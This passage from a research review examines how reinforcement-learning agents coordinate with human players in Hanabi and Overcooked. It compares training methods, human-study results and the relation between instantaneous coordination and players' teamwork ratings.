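where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected future score after move $a$, given the history $h$. The second term favours moves that fit the instruction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Because many strategies in Hanabi score almost equally well, a mild preference can decide which one the agent learns without making it a weaker player. The instructed agents averaged about 23.8 with their own copies, close to the 23.96 of an agent trained without instructions.

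Each participant played one game with the agent trained without instructions, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The order was random.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, player not told | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
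| Instructed agent, player told | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

A lost game, in which the pair used up its bombs, counted as zero. Without the lost games, the averages would be 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, about the same in all three conditions, so reading the instruction helped mainly by preventing losses.

Participants who had read the instruction also found the agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy, and the average score more than doubled. The agents' policies were the same with or without the instruction, and so was their IC in self-play. An agent's IC alone therefore cannot determine whether people will be able to work with it, because that also depends on what they know.

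The experiment is too small to show how large the benefit is, with standard errors of two to three points on each average. Participants also knew whether they had read an instruction, which may have influenced their ratings. The instruction covered both giving and interpreting hints, so it may have improved their play in both roles. Even so, the result suggests that people can use an unfamiliar convention immediately if it can be stated in a sentence or two.

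The agent trained without an instruction also did well in cross-play but poorly with people. Separate runs averaged 23.77 with each other, while people averaged 9.8 with the same kind of agent and lost half their games. Hu and Sadigh had trained every run from the same off-belief agent, which probably made the runs more compatible with each other than with a newcomer.

### Training with models of people

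Developers can also adapt the agent to people's habits instead of asking people to learn the agent's. Two projects did this with very different amounts of human data.

Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes Cyclone, an agent that began as an imitation of the author's own play. Cyclone values a move by considering twelve factors that people pay attention to, such as whether a card is playable or a hint singles out one card. The value of move $a$ is

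$$\mathrm{value}(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i\,h_i(a)$$

where $h_i(a)$ is usually the probability that the move will bring about event $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives that event. Suppose that playing a playable card has weight 1 and discarding a safe card has weight 0.1. A card with a 50% chance of being playable is then worth 0.5 if played, while discarding a card that is certainly safe is worth 0.1, so the agent plays.

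Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and searched for the weights that reproduced as many of them as possible. The search changed four weights at a time, lowering, keeping or raising each one, which gives $3^4=81$ combinations. The best imitation chose the same move as Kantack 64.2% of the time. He measured this on the decisions he had used to choose the weights, so the imitation would probably match new decisions less often. He then used the same search to tune one agent to score well with this imitation and another to score well with a copy of itself.

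These two versions of Cyclone learned to treat hints differently. The version trained with a copy of itself gave a weight of 5 to playing a card that a hint had singled out. The version trained with the humanlike partner gave this a weight of only 1.5, because people more often single out unplayable cards. It still kept its own hints strict, with a penalty of 5 for singling out an unplayable card, while the penalty for an ordinary misplay was 1 in both versions. It thus learned to give reliable hints while relying less on the hints it received. Self-play cannot easily produce this combination, because both players have the same habits.

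In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents that were new to them. Cyclone won with an average score of 16.5, about four points ahead of an off-belief agent. However, an off-belief agent later did best with the human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built in 2025. The two tests may have used different versions of the off-belief agent, and the proxies imitate players who share an established set of conventions.

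Kantack suggests that Cyclone may be a better partner than a person. Kantack bases this on games during development with only two people, who averaged 17 together and more than 20 with Cyclone. The lower average in the contest shows how much such a result can depend on who is playing. Kantack reports scores but not whether the players could follow what Cyclone was doing.

The other project, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), first used about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena to train a clone, which predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time. An established method would then train an agent to play as well as possible with this clone. However, the agent may find odd moves that make the clone play well but would confuse a person.

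Their solution was to penalize moves that people seldom make. They did so at three stages:

1. A search program looked for better moves than the clone's while staying close to human play. The researchers varied how close it had to stay, which produced models of players at different levels of skill.
2. They trained an agent to play well with these models, again with a preference for humanlike moves.
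3. During games with people, the agent searched ahead from its current position to catch serious mistakes, but otherwise kept to its trained policy.

In the search, the probability of choosing a move is

$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Q(h,a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ is the policy the agent should stay close to and $Q(h,a)$ is again the expected future score. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the anchor counts. At the second stage, the agent simply picks the move with the highest value of $Q+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{clone}}$. Suppose that the clone gives one move a probability of 80% and another 20%. The agent then chooses the rarer move only if it is worth at least $\lambda\ln 4$ more points. With the researchers' value of $\lambda=0.1$, that is about 0.14 points. This is enough to rule out an arbitrary signal that gains almost nothing,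 but not a clearly better move.

At the third stage, the anchor is the trained agent's own policy, and $\lambda$ is 2. With the same probabilities, the less likely move would have to be better by about 2.8 points to be preferred. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ high because they used search to prevent disasters in unfamiliar positions, where a neural network's choices can be arbitrarily bad.

Fifty-six people with a wide range of experience took part. Each played one game with this agent, one with an agent trained on the plain clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. All partners were anonymous, chat was off, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not identify them. The table gives average scores grouped by how participants described their own level, with lost games counted as zero.

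| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain-clone agent | With the regularized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The human experts averaged 23 points with other experts but only 9 with beginners. Experts in online communities share a few well-known sets of conventions, which beginners have not learned. A beginner may therefore find an expert as hard to play with as a trained agent, and for a similar reason. People's failure to follow an AI teammate may thus not be specific to AI. Games between human strangers are a fairer comparison than games between experienced partners.

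Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent was a better partner than the experts for this mixed group. Its lead was 2.64 points, but the averages have standard errors of 1.28 and 1.47. If the two sets of games were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.95, so the lead could easily be due to chance. A test comparing each participant's own games might be more precise, but the paper does not report one. The difference between the two agents was not significant either. The researchers found it hard to recruit more players and arrange anonymous games.

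They therefore ran another experiment in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. The experts averaged 22.23 out of 25 in 113 games with the regularized agent and 21.21 in 111 games with the other (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with the regularized agent and 23% with the other (p = 0.058). Both agents did well, and neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

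The experts in the earlier experiment had averaged 16.93 in a single game with the plain-clone agent. Practice may explain part of the improvement to 21.21, though payment for every point and differences between the groups could also have contributed. Both experiments compared only scores, so they cannot show whether the experts came to understand the agents or liked playing with them.

### Hints that resemble what they mean

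An agent may not need human data if its design helps it learn the kind of signal people find natural. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to explain what ordinary networks lack. Someone who speaks no English can ask for strawberries by waving a red hat, because the hat and the fruit are the same colour.

The agents were tested on a game with a hinter and a guesser, who each hold five cards. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C, and both players see both hands. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the pair scores 1 if the guesser then picks a card that matches the target. Random play scores 0.28 on average.

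A person would usually show the card most like the target. People can also reason from what the hinter did not show. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter holds 1B and 3C. If the hinter shows 3C, the target is probably 2A, because the hinter would have shown 1B to indicate 1B. The hint works even though 3C and 2A have nothing in common.

An ordinary network receives a description of the cards and has a separate output for each possible choice. Nothing in its structure connects the choice "show 2B" with the description of a 2B card. Ma and colleagues instead gave the network the features of each possible action together with the features of the cards. It compares all of them using attention, a calculation that weights each item by how well it matches the others, and returns a value for that action:

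$$Q_k=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Mean}(\mathrm{Attention}(O_1,\dots,O_n,A_k))\big)$$

Here $O_1,\dots,O_n$ are the cards, $A_k$ is a possible action, and MLP is an ordinary network that turns the averaged result into a single number. The agent repeats the calculation for each action and chooses the one with the highest value.

The agents trained only in self-play. Ordinary networks scored about 0.85 with their training partners and 0.27 with agents from other runs, which is no better than chance. Runs of the new design fell into two groups, one whose agents matched similar cards and one whose agents matched cards that were as different as possible. Agents from separate runs averaged 0.77 when both came from the first group, 0.71 when both came from the second, and close to zero when they came from different groups.

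Ma and colleagues also tried Other-Play with an ordinary network, and it scored only 0.35 across runs. Off-belief learning did no better than chance, because it ignores the partner's reasons for choosing a hint, and hints in this game carry no other information.

In the human test, ten university students each gave hints in 15 games. Other students and the trained agents then guessed from those hints. Nobody learned whether a guess was right, so the players could not adapt to each other. The students scored 0.75 with one another, and agents from the group that matched similar cards scored 0.77 with the students' hints. Those agents also picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games. Agents with the ordinary network scored barely above chance and picked the same card as the human guesser in 40.7% of games.

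The agents reached this level without training on human games, but Ma and colleagues still used knowledge of people when they chose which group to test. The training did not determine whether a run would match similar or different cards. An agent that matched different cards would probably have misread most of the students' hints, even though its rule is just as simple and just as dependent on the partner's move. In this small game, a developer could tell whether an agent was likely to read people's hints correctly by checking which group it belonged to.

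The human test also covered only one direction of communication. The students gave hints to the agents but never had to guess from an agent's hint.

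## People playing Overcooked and other real-time games with trained agents

Overcooked has no hidden cards or hints, so private codes should cause less trouble there than in Hanabi. But a person still has to judge, usually in a fraction of a second, where the agent is going and which job it will do next.

### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues expected agents trained only with each other to do badly with people, because such agents act as if their partner will make the best move. In their example, an agent chooses a branch of a decision tree worth 8 points, but its partner then makes the wrong move and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

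Their remedy was to train an agent with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to predict a person's next move. One of these clones learned from half of the recordings and became the agent's training partner. Another learned from the other half and stood in for people in tests. Instead of maximizing its average score with a copy of itself, $V(\pi,\pi)$, the new agent learned a best response to the clone:

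$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;V(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{clone}})$$

The clones were crude and sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made a clone move at random once it had spent three steps in one place. In most kitchens the agent had to start training in self-play and switch to the clone gradually, because agents that began with a competent clone tended to let it earn all the points.

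Self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but with the test clone they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. The best-response agent did much better with the clone. An agent can evidently be a poor partner even without conventions left over from training. A planning program tested in two of the kitchens had none, since it worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks at every step. It also did badly with the test clone, apparently because it planned for a partner who moved without hesitation and the clone was much slower.

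Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent: a self-play agent, an agent trained in a small population, or the best response to the clone. The best-response agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Overall it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

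These results leave out 41 games. In some, the player did nothing or the game ended early, and in others the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that the uncooperative players were testing the agent's limits, since they knew it was an AI. But players who couldn't understand the agent might behave similarly. When the researchers included these games, the lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

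### Partners that would not give way

Carroll and colleagues also describe what they saw go wrong, though they call these observations speculative. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot when the partner was busy filling the bottom one. In the smallest kitchen, an agent carrying a soup kept trying the same route to the serving counter, even when a person was in the way and another route was open.

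People worked out which route the agent would take and kept clear of it. They could follow the agent well enough, but they had to do all the adapting. The researchers guess this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the clone, which cannot learn during a game.

The best-response agent usually adapted to the person's route when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a plate to the pot, it took the shortest path even if a person was in the way.

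### Fictitious co-play

Training with a clone might help because the clone's moves are more random than a self-play agent's, rather than because they resemble a person's. The randomness would teach its partner to cope with a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their population agents had trained with several partners and still did badly. But that population had only three members, which Strouse and colleagues suggest may have been too few to keep any variety.

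Strouse and colleagues tested a much larger and more varied set of training partners, without using any human games. They call their method fictitious co-play:

1. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play from different random starts, so that the agents could settle on different conventions.
2. They kept three versions of each agent: one before any training, one from the point where it earned about half its final score, and one from the end.
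3. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from this pool.

If $\pi_k$ is the policy of the $k$th partner, the new agent's policy is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}V(\pi,\pi_k)$$

The partners cannot learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, it scores better if it watches which way its partner is moving and goes the same way.

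The researchers also trained an agent without the earlier versions, so its pool contained only the 32 finished agents. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in games of 540 steps.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

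Both pools contained agents from all 32 training runs, with the conventions they had settled on, but the agent that had trained only with finished partners delivered less than half as many soups with the clone as the other agent did. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice with weak partners, although half-trained agents may also have added some conventions. Pool size mattered less. With the clone, four training runs were enough for 8.4 soups, and increasing the number from 32 to 128 added almost nothing.

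Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved during their Overcooked games, and a self-play agent has had little practice with a partner who stands still. This may explain much of what goes wrong between people and these agents. An agent may fail with a person because it has never had to deal with someone slow, even if nothing it does is hard to understand.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled sequence of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with the self-play agent, the population agent or the best response to a clone (p < 0.001 for each). Players earned ten cents per soup, for an average bonus of $6.74, which is about 3.4 soups per game across all partners.

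Players also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other agent, but the evidence is weaker. Their preference for it over the best response to a clone was only just significant (p = 0.047), despite its clear lead in soups delivered. In two of the kitchens, players sometimes preferred other agents.

The fictitious co-play agent used both pots almost equally, as people did, while every other agent used one much more than the other. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except the one that keeps the cooks apart, which suggests it spent less time blocked. One player noticed that some partners went around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The same player found it most efficient when a partner kept to one job, because that left the other free. A person can evidently value both a partner that adapts to them and one that is easy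 to adapt to.

### Whether agents need human data

Strouse and colleagues present their result as evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data. It does show this for Overcooked, but the comparison was with a fairly weak model of people. Their clones learned from five recorded games per kitchen, split between the training clone and the test clone, a third less data than Carroll and colleagues used. In Hanabi, by contrast, the best response to a clone scored higher with human proxies than fictitious co-play did. Hanabi players share conventions that self-play is unlikely to produce, while much of what an Overcooked player needs to know follows from the layout of the kitchen.

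Fictitious co-play also assumes that the person wants what the score rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so every partner in the training pool cooks only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions fetches tomatoes anyway, the agent spoils their soup because it never trained with a partner who wanted anything but onion soup. The person can see exactly what the agent is doing, and sticking to onion soup may even be the better way to score points.

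Later methods try to cover more kinds of partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which trains a model on the play of a simulated population and uses it to generate new partners. The model can also learn from as few as 20 to 50 human games.

### Agents that identify their partner's style

An agent trained with many partners may develop a cautious style that suits all of them moderately well. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which instead tries to identify what kind of partner it has and respond accordingly. The researchers first train a network to predict the moves of varied artificial agents, then sort the styles it finds into clusters. The agent then practises with partners generated from each cluster.

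During a game, the program gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$, which represents how well that cluster explains the partner's behaviour. After each move by the partner it updates the weights:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c^{\mathrm{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the probability that cluster $c$ assigned to the partner's actual move, $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and the $\tilde w_c$ add up to 1. The second step gives every cluster a small share of the weight, so the program never rules any cluster out completely.

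Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, and $\eta$ is 1. The partner plays in style A for 20 moves, each with a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B. The partner then switches to style B, and the probabilities are reversed. Without sharing, the program needs more than 20 further moves to favour B, because it first has to cancel all the evidence for A. With $\alpha=0.05$ it needs only three. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game, and a version of the agent without sharing failed to adjust.

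In the human study of TALENTS, 119 people played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. The kitchens had two recipes, orders that expired and dishes that could burn. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with an ordinary best response to a population. Players also rated TALENTS higher than the ordinary best response for fluency and trust, but not clearly higher than GAMMA, so a method can improve the score without clearly improving how people rate it.

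The researchers excluded inactive players and those who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 86 people were included in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings, so the second comparison was less likely to detect a difference between TALENTS and GAMMA.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer account of the method, describes how the agent chooses high-level actions, such as picking up a plate, instead of single steps. This leaves less room for odd movement habits and may make the agent easier to follow, regardless of how well it identifies partners.

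Adapting to every style can also lower an agent's score. In tests with artificial partners, TALENTS averaged 431 points across four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA and 195 for the ordinary best-response agent. But in the kitchen that separates the cooks, TALENTS averaged 28 and the best-response agent averaged 70. Li and colleagues suspect that an agent prepared for uncooperative partners does worse where each cook has to stick to a fixed job.

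### Learning from earlier games with the same person

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Coordination Transformer, a network built like a small language model. The researchers first trained 36 partners with different hidden preferences, along with a best-response agent for each. The network then learned to predict the best-response agent's next move from a record of earlier games. When it plays with someone new, it uses records of up to five recent games with that person to choose its moves, without any change to the network itself.

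In the human study, 36 people each played 32 games in the ring-shaped kitchen, eight in a row with each of four agents. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew which agent was which. The imitation agent copied the moves of the best responses without using earlier games. Two others had trained with partner populations that differed either in how they moved or in what they preferred.

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Times chosen as best |
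|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with partners that moved differently | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation agent | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with partners that had different preferences | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The Coordination Transformer leads the next agent by about half a soup per game. The reported margins on the two agents' average scores are 9.5 and 5.1 points, so this lead is rather uncertain. The votes are more convincing, since each agent would have received about nine if people had chosen at random.

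People did not always give higher-scoring agents better ratings. The imitation agent scored about ten points more than the agent trained with partners of different preferences, but people rated it lower for collaboration and adaptivity. Players' comments also suggest that adapting mattered to them. They mentioned the Coordination Transformer adapting to them nine times, more than for any other agent.

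Tests with artificial partners alone would have given a misleading ranking. In the same kitchen, the agent trained with partners that had different preferences scored highest with artificial partners, at 41.1, while the Coordination Transformer scored 38.3. With people, the Coordination Transformer scored highest and the other agent lowest.

TALENTS and the Coordination Transformer both choose their moves largely based on what their partner does, and people rated both at least as highly as the alternatives, so high responsiveness does not by itself put people off. But these agents respond to a person's general style, which they infer from many moves, whereas instantaneous coordination (IC) measures the dependence between one move and the next. The ratings measured trust, fluency and adaptivity, and do not measure how well players understood what the agent intended.

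### Rewarding influence on teammates

Agents can also coordinate too little. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) describes a kitchen where three cooks do best by passing ingredients along a line. Agents trained with two standard methods earned 68% and 63% less reward than a simple hand-written passing routine. Putting an onion where a teammate can reach it earns no immediate reward, so the agents seldom learned to do it.

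To encourage this kind of help, Sheng and Paleja added a reward for influence during training. The influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewards any effect on another agent's behaviour. This version rewards an action only if it makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. For agent $i$ in a team of $n$, the reward is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big[\,q(y_j\mid o,a_i)-\omega(y_j\mid o),\;0\,\big]$$

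where $y_j$ is the event that teammate $j$ makes a key move within the next four steps. A key move is the one that should do most to change where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. Both $q$ and $\omega$ estimate the probability of this event from the current situation $o$, but only $q$ also takes account of agent $i$'s action $a_i$. If placing an onion on the counter raises the chance of a follow-up from 20% to 70%, an agent with one teammate earns 0.5.

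In the three-cook passing kitchen, the four-step window raised the average score by about 32% over a version that counted only the next step, because a teammate often has to walk somewhere before it can respond. Extending the window to seven steps lowered the score by about as much, probably because more of the follow-ups would have happened anyway. IC has the same limitation as the one-step version, so it would miss much of this cooperation.

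Sheng and Paleja also tried rewarding handovers, in which one agent puts an object down and another soon picks it up. Average scores in the passing kitchen were 48.0 with this bonus, 105.1 without any bonus and 155.5 with the influence reward. Some teams could get stuck passing objects back and forth to collect the bonus. The agents' moves would then depend closely on each other, and probably produce a high IC, but the team would make hardly any soup.

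Sheng and Paleja used the influence reward to produce a set of artificial teams, but not to train the agent that people played with. They trained that agent to work with members of those teams and gave it an extra reward for moving the game towards the patterns of the higher-scoring teams.

Of the thirty people in the human study, ten played alone with an agent and twenty played in pairs with an agent as a third player. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with the new agent, GAMMA and another agent trained for variety. In the passing kitchen, the ten people without a human partner averaged 251.4 points with the new agent, 217.0 with the variety-trained agent and 173.7 with GAMMA. The p-value for the comparison with GAMMA was 0.0039. With ten participants, a two-sided test of this kind reaches that value only if all ten scored higher with the new agent.

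In the kitchen that separates the cooks, the human pairs averaged 479.1 with the new agent, compared with 435.1 and 423.0. Both differences were also significant, but the other eight of the twelve comparisons were not significant. Each comparison had only ten people or pairs, so a moderate advantage could easily have gone undetected.

The results fit the idea that an agent can help by influencing a person, but they do not test it directly. Sheng and Paleja compared whole methods, so the gains could come from the artificial teams, the extra reward for steering the game, or both. To isolate influence, they would have to give people two agents that differ only in the steering reward and measure how much each affects its partner. In the three-player games, people still trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

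One player in the study by Strouse and colleagues found it difficult when partners "did not work on the same goal together but acted independently". Another called some partners chaotic and could not find a way to adapt to them. Training that rewards helpful influence would benefit an agent that ignores its partner, but it might make a chaotic agent worse if the agent learned to influence its training partners through signals that a person cannot read. A low score or a poor rating alone is not enough to tell which problem a team has.

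### Skill, collisions and speed

Joint training has also produced agents that help people win. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in *Quake III Arena*. They trained together in a population, using only the screen image and the game's points. In a large tournament, they won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. They also followed other players and defended, behaviors a human teammate could recognize without knowing anything about their training.

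This is a good counterexample to the idea that jointly trained agents are of little use to people. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the advantage in such games may come from the agents' individual ability. An agent that is very good at taking flags will raise its team's win rate even if its teammates can't predict what it will do next. Individual ability helps much less in Hanabi, because players depend on each other for information.

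Skill causes a similar problem in Overcooked. In kitchens where one cook can do everything, a fast agent can deliver most of the soups while its partner stands aside, and the team's score will look like good cooperation. The kitchen that separates the cooks prevents this. The kitchens also differ in how often the players can collide. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version in which two players who head for the same square at the same time both stay where they are. An agent that does not give way in a narrow corridor can therefore stop the whole team. The project also added on-screen arrows showing the agent's predicted moves. A player can use such arrows to keep out of the agent's way without knowing why it is making those moves.

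Game speed varies a good deal between studies. Carroll and colleagues ran 400 steps in 60 seconds, and Strouse and colleagues ran 300 in the same time. Li and colleagues limited their agents to the action rate of an average human player. Sheng and Paleja removed the time pressure by making the game wait until everyone had chosen a move, so 400 steps took three to six minutes. This gave their players time to think about what the agent was doing, which players in the faster games often lacked. A person who cannot follow an agent at full speed might follow it easily at a slower one.

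Speed also makes IC hard to interpret in these games. A step in the study by Carroll and colleagues lasted 0.15 seconds, which is less time than most people need to react to something they see, so a person's response to the agent's move would usually come at least two steps later. IC would miss most of these responses even if the person had understood the agent perfectly.

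## The study that compared instantaneous coordination with human ratings

None of the experiments with people described so far compared players' opinions of an agent with its IC. Siu and colleagues did so in 2025. They were looking for a measure that developers could calculate from games between machines and that would predict whether people liked an agent as a teammate, and IC was one of ten candidates. An agent in training plays far more games than people could rate, so developers could use such a measure in the training reward in place of human opinion.

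### Machine games and human games

The researchers collected published Hanabi agents, some hand-written and some trained, and had every pair play 125 games. They then chose eight agents for people to play with, aiming for a wide range of values on the ten measures. HolmesBot, SmartBot and RandomBot follow hand-written rules. Any-Play, Other-Play and three off-belief agents (levels 1, 2 and 4) were trained with reinforcement learning.

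The study does not include agents trained on human games, such as the regularized agent of Hu and colleagues, because their developers had not released them. Siu and colleagues expected such agents to have IC values close to an experienced human player's. But they did not measure a human player's IC, so the study cannot show what IC a partner would have if people already knew how to interpret its moves.

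The experiment had 245 participants, but a server fault lost the scores of four, leaving 241. Most came from a pool of volunteers at an MIT research laboratory, and 93 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. After instructions and a comprehension test, each person played four games with each of two agents, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned $5, plus $1 for every point of their average score.

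The screen had a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which players could press at any time. The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves, to avoid influencing what people noticed.

After four games with an agent, participants responded to eight statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers added six of the answers to get the teamwork rating. They give its range as 0 to 35, although the sum of six seven-point answers should span 36 points. At the end, participants compared their two agents on seven questions, including which one they had understood better. An agent did about equally well in these comparisons whether participants had played with it first or second.

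### The IC values and the ratings

Siu and colleagues plot the teamwork ratings but don't give the averages as numbers, so the last column of this table is based on their descriptions of the ratings. The two score columns come from games between machines.

| Agent | IC | Score with its own copy | Score with other algorithms | Teamwork rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolmesBot | 0.450 | 20.7 | 6.2 | Low |
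| Any-Play | 0.442 | 23.1 | 16.1 | Low |
| SmartBot | 0.370 | 23.3 | 10.4 | Comparable to Other-Play |
| Other-Play | 0.357 | 23.9 | 16.4 | Low |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 0.329 | 24.2 | 13.5 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 0.271 | 23.4 | 14.8 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 0.163 | 21.3 | 12.5 | Among the highest |
| RandomBot | 0.023 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Lowest |

The off-belief agents' ratings show that people can like a trained agent better than a rule-based one, which the 2021 experiment had left open. The paper describes Other-Play's ratings less consistently. It calls them comparable to SmartBot's, but elsewhere says that Other-Play and Any-Play had markedly lower ratings than the other agents.

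The paper does not specify whether the IC values come from games between copies or from games between different agents. Another of its measures suggests an answer. The researchers also calculated the entropy of move-and-reply pairs, which requires the same counts as IC. The three quantities are related by

$$H(A,B)=H(A)+H(B)-\mathrm{IC}$$

where $H(A)$ and $H(B)$ are the entropies of the two players' moves and $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the pairs. Two copies of RandomBot, each with an entropy of 2.912, should therefore have a pair entropy of about 5.80. The published value is 4.109, so the counts must include games with other partners, whose moves were much less varied. The IC values probably come from the same mixed games.

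If so, Any-Play's high IC shows that its moves and those of a mixed group of machine partners depended closely on each other, not that it shares a private code with its own copy. The value could change with a different group. The pair entropy also counts the teammate's move followed by the agent's reply. If IC does the same, a high value means that the agent follows its partner closely, not that the partner follows the agent.

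### The inverted U

Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike both very low and very high IC. An agent whose moves have nothing to do with its partner's is a poor teammate. But they also thought that too much coordination from one move to the next would come at the expense of coordination over several turns. They therefore fitted an upside-down parabola,

$$y=a(x+b)^2+c,\qquad a<0$$

where $x$ is an agent's IC and $y$ is a player's teamwork rating. The predicted rating peaks at $c$, when IC equals $-b$.

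The curve accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings with RandomBot included and 11% without it. The correlation $r$, which for a curve is the square root of that share, was 0.517 with RandomBot and 0.332 without it. Both correlations were the strongest in the paper's main table. The appendix gives slightly different correlations, 0.515 and 0.327. The paper gives a p-value for every straight-line fit but not for the curve.

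The text does not give the position of the peak either, but it can be estimated. The researchers describe Any-Play and HolmesBot as about as far from being preferred as RandomBot. A parabola is symmetrical, so if all three agents have the same rating on it, its peak lies midway between RandomBot's IC and that of the other two, at about 0.23. The level 2 and level 1 off-belief agents have the ICs closest to that value.

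RandomBot is the only agent far to the left of that peak. It seldom scores more than a point or two, so people would rate it poorly whatever its IC. The main pattern among the other seven is that people rated the three agents with the lowest IC highly and the two with the highest IC poorly. The curve was nearly the same without RandomBot, but the left side of the curve must then depend largely on the level-1 off-belief agent, which people liked. A competent agent with an IC of around 0.1 would be a much better test of whether people dislike too little coordination.

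The reason for expecting a peak also needs testing. An agent could respond closely to its partner's last move and still remember a hint for ten turns, so one kind of coordination need not replace the other. To find out, researchers could calculate

$$I(a_t^A;\,a_{t+k}^B)$$

for $k=3$, 5, 7 and so on, since the players alternate and B moves only at odd distances from A. IC is the case where $k=1$. If the trade-off is real, agents with high IC should have low values at the longer distances. Siu and colleagues included no measure of coordination over several turns.

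### Other predictors

The table gives the correlation between each measure and the teamwork rating. All except the one for IC come from straight-line fits, and an asterisk marks correlations that were not significant at the study's corrected threshold of 0.00278.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| IC (curve) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Variety of moves (action entropy) | −0.086* | 0.301 |
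| Variety of move-and-reply pairs | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Same move for the same idea in any context | −0.028* | −0.218 |
| Score with the human player | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with other runs of the same algorithm | – | 0.234 |
| Score with other algorithms | 0.370 | 0.047* |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058* |
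| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |

RandomBot greatly affects these figures because it has the most varied moves and the lowest rating. Including it hides the positive correlation between action entropy and rating among the other agents.

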